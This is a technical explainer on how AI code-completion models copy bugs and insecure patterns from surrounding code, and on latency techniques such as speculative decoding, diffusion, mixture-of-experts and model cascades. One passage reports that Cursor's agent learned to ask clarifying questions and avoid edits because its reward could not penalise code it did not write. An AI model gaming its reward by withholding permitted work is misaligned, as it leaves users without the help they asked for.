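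The fix failed in one of the 19 previously troublesome situations that the teams used to screen versions of the model. The version without completion training passed all 19. The released version passed 18, and every version they evaluated with completion training duplicated code in the remaining case. After further testing, the teams judged the effect limited and accepted it in return for better completions.

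A rule can detect a duplicated line by comparing text. A copied off-by-one error is harder to detect because the new function has different names and the same loop may be correct in other code. A vendor could take a more promising approach by building a grader similar to the separate one for misplaced insertions. It would look for bugs in the prompt and check whether the suggestion repeats them. Microsoft's teams don't describe such a grader.

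### What changes when a model can rewrite code

An append-only model has to work around a flawed line, as in the earlier `largest_refund` example. Copilot's unified model writes each edit as a line number, the lines to delete and the lines to add, so it could fix the wrong comparison directly:

```
refunds.py:4
-        if refund < largest:
+        if refund > largest:
+            largest = refund
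+    return largest
```

The ability to rewrite existing bugs could matter more than any change in how the model imitates context. In Dinh and colleagues' test of the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen model, the bug already in the function accounted for about 38 of the 52 points in the correctness gap. A model that could rewrite the bug would have a chance to recover those 38 points.

An example from VS Code shows the difference in a small program about feeding penguins. The developer has typed `class Fa`. Copilot's older system always tried its completion model first, and that model could only add to `Fa`, so it suggested `FastingPenguin`. The unified model replaced `Fa` with `Fish`, which fits a program that already passes a fish to its feeding function. Microsoft chose this example, and a half-typed name isn't really a bug. The example shows that the new system can correct what was typed instead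 of continuing it, but not how often it makes the right choice between the two.

To fix a bug, the model must also detect it and produce the right replacement. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026) reports on models instructed to fix insecure code. Larger models succeeded more reliably, and the best fixed 90% of cases. But in 16% of all repairs, the model removed the insecure code without adding a safe version, for example by deleting a weak method of scrambling passwords and storing them as plain text. An inline model has a harder task because it gets no warning that the code has a flaw.

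Training data can also discourage repairs. GitHub first trained its next edit model on internal pull requests, which are proposed code changes submitted for review. The model tended not to edit unfinished code and often did nothing, so GitHub recorded real editing sessions instead. The unified model's prompt includes an instruction not to undo the developer's last change "unless there are obvious typos or errors". This allows the model to fix a misspelt name, but perhaps not a plausible-looking comparison that the developer has just typed.

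Developers also dismiss rewrites more often than ghost text. In the release test of the unified model, they dismissed 5.29% of the suggestions that appeared in other forms, compared with 1.74% of ghost text. The suggestions also differed in content, so form alone may not explain the gap. Still, a reward based only on acceptance would probably steer a model towards continuing code rather than correcting it.

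Rewriting existing code can spread errors too. When a developer renames a variable in one place, a next edit model can rename it everywhere else. If the developer instead adds a stray `- 1` to one loop, the same ability could lead the model to suggest that change in ten correct loops. An append-only model could repeat the error in a new loop, but it couldn't change the existing ones.

### Does suggesting nothing prevent copied errors?

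A model can avoid copying a bug by making no suggestion. In Copilot's training, the judge's pass mark is lower for an abstention than for an edit. Microsoft's teams found that this leniency in ambiguous cases led to better results with users. On one of their benchmarks, the released model made no edit in 47% of situations.

Abstention seems to remove mostly suggestions that developers would have rejected. In the table, the estimated change in the number of accepted suggestions is the change in suggestions shown multiplied by the change in acceptance rate.

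| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edits, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edits, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |

Developers saw about a fifth to a quarter fewer suggestions but accepted nearly as many as before. Copied bugs enter a project only through accepted suggestions, so unless those also became more accurate, these releases would have introduced about as many copied bugs as the previous releases did.

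A vendor can withhold some suggestions without retraining the main model. JetBrains trained small filters on records of which suggestions developers accepted, using signals such as typing speed and details of the completion. de Moor and colleagues report that filtering raised the acceptance rate by 46.5% in Java, 32.9% in Python and 47.6% in Kotlin. The share of code written by completion fell by an estimated 10% to 14%, though this could have been due to chance. Because the filters are trained to predict acceptance, they will probably hide suggestions that look wrong but miss a copied bug that looks right because it matches the rest of the file.

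Rewards can also make a model too cautious. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trained its coding agent on user feedback. The agent began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward couldn't penalise code the agent hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and changed the reward. An inline model with a similar flaw in its reward might make no suggestions around messy code, which would prevent copied errors but also mean it offered no fixes.

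A lack of suggestions can also mislead developers. Lyu and colleagues point out that if a security fix needs several edits and the model stops suggesting them after the first, the developer may think the fix is complete.

Copilot users can now choose how readily it makes suggestions. *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness* (Steenhoek and Abdullaev, 2026) defines low eagerness as fewer suggestions and smaller edits, and high eagerness as the opposite. A developer in a file with many known bugs might reasonably choose the low setting, which should reduce the amount of new code that could contain a copied bug but may also hide some fixes.

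### What does a larger teacher pass on?

A distilled model learns how to handle flawed code from its teacher's answers. If the teacher fixed the stray `- 1`, the student has examples of fixing it, but if the teacher copied the bug, the student learns to copy it too. If all the training files were clean, the student learns little about fixing or copying bugs.

A distilled model's rate of copying errors could therefore be closer to its teacher's than its size would suggest. If the teacher copies a certain kind of bug more often than the student would, training on the teacher's answers could raise the student's rate. If only the teacher recognises a bug, distillation could lower the student's rate, provided the student learns to recognise the bug too. If it can't, it may learn when the teacher tends to make corrections without learning which corrections are right.

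Vendors can filter or redirect what the teacher model passes on. Zed told its teacher model to treat the developer's latest edits as intentional, which probably removed some useful corrections along with the annoying ones. Microsoft used a frontier model to write target answers only for three sets of examples, which covered invalid edits, misplaced insertions and completions that were too short. Microsoft did not intend any of these sets to teach the unified model to handle bugs in the surrounding code.

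Some of its ghost text examples were distilled from Copilot's original completion model and filtered by a language model judge, according to VS Code. The original model was a less promising teacher because it could only append text, so its answers contain no examples of repairing the line before the cursor. The judge could remove answers with an obvious copied bug but couldn't correct them.

### A test of trained models on insecure context

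The closest test of how post-trained products handle flawed context is by Lyu and colleagues, who studied security in next edit suggestions. They built 410 test cases from insecure patterns in popular Java projects. In the tests of context, they kept the code at the cursor safe and put insecure code or secret data elsewhere in the prompt. They ran the cases on Zed's open model Zeta, using the version trained from Qwen2.5-Coder.

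| Material in the prompt | Where it was | Insecure suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| A secret key | A recently viewed settings file | 70% |
| An unsafe database query | The edit history, with safe queries in the current file | 33% |
| A password or key that the developer had typed and then undone | The edit history | 100% |
| Unsafe file handling | Test code in another file | 100% |
| No insecure example, only a task needing encryption or hashing | – | 90% |

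Not all of these percentages can count as copying. In the last row, Zeta used weak cryptography in 90% of runs with no bad example to follow, so that must have come from training. The unsafe file handling might also have come from training. Lyu and colleagues can't rule this out because they didn't run a matching prompt with safe test code.

The secret keys and undone passwords are much stronger evidence. A model is very unlikely to produce a particular secret unless it is in the prompt, so Zeta was copying in those cases, and its post-training hadn't taught it not to. The editor also contributed to the undone password cases, because it kept deleted text in the edit history that it sent to the model. Copilot may have a milder form of this problem. In Microsoft's survey of 25 people using the unified model, one described suggestions that restored text they had just deleted.

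The unsafe queries had the lowest rate, perhaps because the current file contained safe ones. That would fit the earlier evidence that models follow a repeated pattern more than a single example. But the test used a different type of flaw for each part of the prompt, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

Lyu and colleagues also tried 120 of the cases by hand in Copilot, Cursor, Zed and another editor, Trae. On average, 77.92% of the results were insecure, close to Zeta's 74.44% across all its tests. These averages include tasks such as replacing one software library with another, where the insecure result wasn't necessarily copied. The tests probably predate both Zeta2 and Copilot's unified model.

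The study can't show whether post-training increased or reduced error copying, because it didn't test Qwen2.5-Coder before Zed trained it. A direct comparison is now possible with Zeta2 and its base model, Seed-Coder-8B, because the weights of both are public. Researchers could give both models the same files with and without a bug, and count how often each one copied the bug, fixed it or suggested nothing. Both models have the same number of parameters, so any difference would come from Zed's training and the prompt format that goes with it.

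## How can completion models grow without becoming slower?

A vendor can use a larger completion model without making developers wait longer if it saves time elsewhere, for example by having the model write fewer tokens. It can also add parameters that are active for only some tokens, or keep a small model and send only some requests to a large one. The choice of method matters for error copying because the tests that compared model sizes on buggy code mainly used dense models, in which every parameter is active for every token.

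| Technique | What it saves | What can grow |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative decoding | Passes through the model during decode | Active parameters |
| Prompt caching | Repeated prefill | Active parameters or prompt length |
| Shorter output and fewer calls | Tokens to write and models to wait for | Active parameters |
| Progressive display | Waiting for the end of a suggestion | Active parameters or suggestion length |
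| Diffusion | Passes through the model during decode | Active parameters |
| Mixture-of-experts | Computation per token | Total parameters |
| Better training | Nothing, but it adds no delay | Training data |
| Cascades | Calls to a large model | The large model, and its share of requests |

These savings can be combined. With an empty cache, the estimated limit for a dense model at 150 ms on one H100 was just under 9 billion parameters. If the cache already holds 3,900 of the prompt's 4,000 tokens, the limit rises to about 16 billion. If each pass through the model also yields two tokens on average instead of one, it rises to about 31 billion. Faster chips would raise it further.

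### Checking a guess instead of writing each token

In speculative decoding, the model receives a draft, a guess at how its answer will begin. It processes all the draft's tokens at once, as it does with a prompt, and computes which token it would have written at each position. The software keeps the draft up to the first mismatch, and the model continues from there. Checking five tokens takes little longer than writing one, because either way the chip spends most of the time moving the weights from memory. If the software always picks the most probable token, the final text is the same as without a draft.

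Copilot's extension builds its draft from the current file. Suppose a developer has typed the first line of a function, and the unified model responds by adding the body:

```
refunds.py:0
-def total_refunds(refunds):
+def total_refunds(refunds):
+    return sum(refunds)
```

To insert code in this format, the model has to give a position, delete the line there and write it again. The extension already has all of that text, so it supplies the first three lines as the draft. The model then generates only the last line token by token.

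*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports that in a load test, the three-line draft cut the average response time by 20%, from 724 to 577 ms, while a draft with only the file path cut it to 693 ms. Part of the 20% reduction only offsets time that the output format adds, because Copilot's older completion model wrote just the new text. The draft also helps little when the right edit is elsewhere in the file.

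A draft can also include a guess at the new code. In *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026) look for another copy of the line above the cursor and use the code that follows it as the draft. This cut their small model's response time by 19.3%.

In the sales file, the line above the cursor is `total = 0`, which also occurs in `total_sales`. The draft would therefore be the buggy line `for i in range(len(sales) - 1):`. The model would probably confirm the draft as far as `range(len(`, reject `sales`, and write the rest itself. Even if both functions used the same variable name, the software would keep the stray `- 1` only if the model would have written it without the draft. So drafts don't cause error copying, but they make copied code arrive sooner than other code. Since keystrokes cancel late suggestions, developers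 might see slightly more copied code.

### Reusing the prompt

Putting the cursor's position last in Copilot's prompt lets the server reuse cached work when the developer only moves the cursor. Typing changes the file in the prompt, so the server has to process everything after the change again. Copilot's prompt also numbers the lines, so adding a line changes the number of every line below it. Caching therefore saves the most work when the developer is working near the end of a file.

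A vendor can use the time saved to run a larger model or process a longer prompt. A longer prompt can contain more flawed code as well as more correct examples, so it could change how often a model copies errors even if the model stays the same size.

### Writing less and calling fewer models

Copilot's older model for nearby edits rewrote everything from two lines before the cursor to five lines after it, even to change one word. A distant edit took two calls, one to choose a line and another to write the edit. In the first phase of its redesign, Microsoft merged these two models into one that writes diff patches, which list only the lines to delete and add. A response can contain several patches, and the extension stores the later ones to show them without another call.

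The merged model's responses had 58.93% fewer tokens, but the average time to display fell by only 6.77%, probably partly because the unchanged, separate completion model still supplied many of the suggestions. Network time and prefill also don't shrink with the output. The 6.77% can't be credited to diff patches alone, because the new system also had a slightly shorter prompt and made fewer calls in sequence.

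The number of calls may affect speed more than the number of tokens. In the second phase, Microsoft compared a single model with the merged edit model and completion model used together, before adapting the extension to the single model. Time to display fell by 10.82%, even though the single model's responses were 19.62% longer than the merged edit model's. But the amount of accepted code still in the file after 30 seconds also fell, by 13.27%. Changes to the extension reduced that loss to an estimated 3.25%, and the remaining loss could have been due to chance.

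Compact edits are also harder to get right. Zed designed its original Zeta model to rewrite larger chunks of code because, in its experience, models weren't very good at granular edits. Microsoft's teams found that quoting an existing line in each patch reduced line-number mistakes, and they wrote 17 rules to detect badly formed patches. Zed has since moved towards shorter output too, and announced its Zeta2.1 update on its blog under the headline "3x Fewer Tokens, 50ms Faster".

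### Showing the beginning early

Progressive display shortens the wait that developers notice without making the model faster. Turning it off in Copilot cut accepted suggestions by 10.22% but may have had little effect on how much code developers kept. The amount of accepted code still in the file after 30 seconds fell by an estimated 1.29%, which could have been due to chance.

Displaying a suggestion early also limits what the editor can check, because a syntax check needs the whole suggestion. A vendor that wants to filter out bad suggestions before anyone sees them has to give up some of the advantage of early display.

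### Editing many tokens at once

Most completion models write one token at a time, from left to right, but a diffusion model can change many positions in the same step. *Diff Diffusion* (Xu, Jiang et al., 2026) describes one that ByteDance built for next edit suggestions. It starts from the existing code and labels each token in the editable region as keep, delete, replace or insert. The next step fills the new gaps, and the process repeats until nothing changes. To correct the comparison in `largest_refund`, the model could mark `<` for replacement in one step and write `>` in the next, while adding missing lines further down.

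On ByteDance's own test with an editable region of 140 tokens, Diff Diffusion took about 5 steps and 415 ms, while a left-to-right model took 126 steps and almost 4 seconds. The gain was much smaller in a randomised test with users, where median model latency fell by 39.0%, from 116 to 70.8 ms. The left-to-right model in that test used speculative decoding, which probably narrowed the gap. Users accepted 24.0% of Diff Diffusion's suggestions and 23.8% of the left-to-right model's.

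Diffusion also has drawbacks. On a public test of code editing, Diff Diffusion was right in 81.33% of cases and the left-to-right model in 83.18%. Caching is only approximate, because each token's stored results depend on the code after it as well as before it. Reusing results for the code after an edit saved about 100 ms when the editable region had 1,024 tokens, but no time when it had 140.

A diffusion model can still behave badly in an editor. Xu and colleagues also tested Mercury Coder, a diffusion model that Zed offers as an alternative to Zeta. It wrongly undid the developer's latest change in 52.5% of the relevant cases, compared with 10.0% for Diff Diffusion and 9.0% for the left-to-right model.

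If latency rises in proportion to size, ByteDance could have used the time it saved to run a model about 1.6 times as large without exceeding the old latency, but it chose faster completions instead. Diff Diffusion began as Dream-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model. It replaced a model trained from Seed-Coder, the family that Zeta2 comes from. The tests of buggy code across model sizes used left-to-right models, so their trends may not hold for a model that can revise what it has written.

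### Adding parameters that are not always active

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token, so the total number of parameters can grow while the computation per token stays the same. According to JetBrains, Mellum2 has 12 billion parameters but uses only 2.5 billion per token, and it runs more than twice as fast as models of similar size.

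The inactive parameters still take up memory. At 8 bits per parameter, Mellum2's weights fill 12 GB, three times as much as the original Mellum's, which is a serious drawback on a laptop. Batching also reduces the saving in decode, because different requests may use different experts and the chip then has to read more of the weights.

Extra parameters don't guarantee better completions either. Thangarajah and colleagues tested several Qwen models on filling in a single missing line of Python.

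| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3 billion | 3 billion | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 30 billion | 3 billion | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 80 billion | 3 billion | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 32 billion | 32 billion | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 480 billion | 35 billion | 72.3% |

Among the three models with 3 billion active parameters, the largest did by far the worst. Thangarajah and colleagues plausibly attribute this to its training for agent work rather than filling gaps, but their test doesn't establish the cause. They gave every model its task as a chat instruction, so even the 3-billion-parameter model wasn't using the fill-in-the-middle format it had trained on. In that format, it solved only 55.2%.

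The 480-billion-parameter model did better than the 32-billion-parameter dense model, although both have about the same number of active parameters. It also scored higher on all nine combinations of language and task in SAFIM, the harder test. In Python control flow, for example, it solved 46.1% of tasks, compared with 15.3% for the dense model. But it is newer and was trained differently, so the extra parameters may not explain the difference.

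It is unclear whether error copying depends on a model's total parameter count or its active parameter count. A model with 80 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active might follow flawed context like a dense model of either size, or like one somewhere in between. Tests of dense models can't show which count matters, because all of a dense model's parameters are active.

### Adding training data

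Training happens before a product ships, so more training adds no delay for the developer. Zed increased its training set about 200-fold for Zeta2, and predictions also became faster.

More data may not help a very small model, as JetBrains found with distillation. The Codex experiment doesn't show how more data affects the correctness gap, because it varied only the number of parameters. The content of the new examples probably matters as much as their number.

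### Sending some requests to a larger model

A cascade answers most requests with a small model and passes the rest to a large one, which the designers of these systems call escalation. Lu and colleagues built a cascade called MCCom. Its local model has 121 million parameters and reaches, on average, 73.8% of the performance of a model with 7 billion. MCCom escalates in two situations:

- The local model's average probability for its first three tokens is below 0.8, so MCCom goes straight to the large model.
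- The developer keeps typing after seeing the local suggestion, which MCCom treats as a rejection.

With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as the large model and code available on both sides of the cursor, the results were as follows.

| System | Exact matches | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Local model alone | 55.2% | 285 ms |
| Large model alone | 67.9% | 623 ms |
| MCCom | 72.6% | 479 ms |

Across the tests, MCCom made 46.3% fewer calls to the large model than a system that always used it. The benefit shrinks when the local model is weak, because the developer then waits for both models. The local model performed worst on calls to a project's own functions and when it had no code from below the cursor. It ran on a fast graphics card that many developers don't have.

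The accuracy figures are optimistic because Lu and colleagues used a simulated developer who accepted a suggestion only if it matched the original code exactly, and so never accepted a wrong suggestion or rejected a right one. When they let the large model make two guesses and kept the better one, it matched in 72.5% of cases, almost the same as MCCom. Much of MCCom's advantage in accuracy may therefore come from having a second guess and a simulated developer who always judges correctly. The measured time also leaves out how long a real developer takes to read and reject the first suggestion.

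Thangarajah and colleagues' SynConfRoute decides when to escalate to a larger model without needing the developer's reaction. It first measures the small model's confidence, again from the first three tokens, and escalates if the score is too low. Otherwise, it inserts the completion into the file and escalates if the code fails a syntax check. The researchers tested it on 833 single-line tasks, pairing the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with the 480-billion-parameter one.

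| Small model's completion | Tasks | What SynConfRoute does |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 270 | Escalates |
| Confident, but doesn't parse | 77 | Escalates |
| Confident, parses and is correct | 397 | Keeps it |
| Confident, parses and is wrong | 89 | Keeps it |

The cascade, which escalates some requests from the small model to the large one, solved 78.9% of the tasks, compared with 63.3% for the small model alone and 71.5% for the large one alone. It can beat the large model because the two models fail on different tasks. Many of the tasks that only the small model solved were simple return statements that the large model indented wrongly, so a vendor that fixed the large model's indentation would probably benefit less from the cascade. An escalated request takes about 0.32 seconds because it has to wait for both models.

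### Would a cascade escalate a confidently copied error?

SynConfRoute would usually keep a confidently copied error. Take the flawed line from the sales example:

```python
    for i in range(len(refunds) - 1):
```

The first three tokens are roughly `for i in`, so the confidence score is fixed before the model reaches the mistake. The line is also valid Python, so it passes the syntax check. Scoring the whole line might not help, because the matching loop above makes the stray `- 1` more probable, which raises the model's confidence. Thangarajah and colleagues tried averaging over all tokens, looking at the least probable token, and adding style and type checks. These either rejected correct completions or made almost no difference.

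Of the completions SynConfRoute kept, 89 (18%) were wrong. Thangarajah and colleagues didn't count how many of these repeated an error from the prompt, but most of them probably didn't, because the tasks came from correct functions.

Some copying breaks the syntax. When Thangarajah and colleagues added a similar solved example to the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter model's pass rate fell from 63.3% to 53.3%. In 52% of the new failures, the model copied the example's indentation, and in 28% it copied the example's content instead of solving the task. A syntax check can catch bad indentation, but copied content often parses.

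MCCom has a better chance, because a developer who notices the bug will probably keep typing and trigger the large model. A developer who misses it will press Tab, and the large model never receives the request. Even when MCCom does escalate, the rejected completion influences what the large model reads. MCCom searches the project again and ranks each snippet with this score:

**score = match with the code around the cursor + confidence × match with the rejected completion**

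If the small model confidently copied a flawed loop, the search will favour similar code, some of which may contain the same bug. The large model's prompt could then contain more flawed examples than the small model's did. Lu and colleagues designed the search to recover useful hints from rejected completions. It raised accuracy slightly overall, but they didn't test it on flawed code.

A vendor could instead send any completion that closely repeats nearby code to the large model. This would catch more copied errors, but it would also escalate many good completions, because repeating a project's own code is often what the developer wants. In Lu and colleagues' validation set, 14.4% of the small model's completions already appeared word for word in the code above the cursor.
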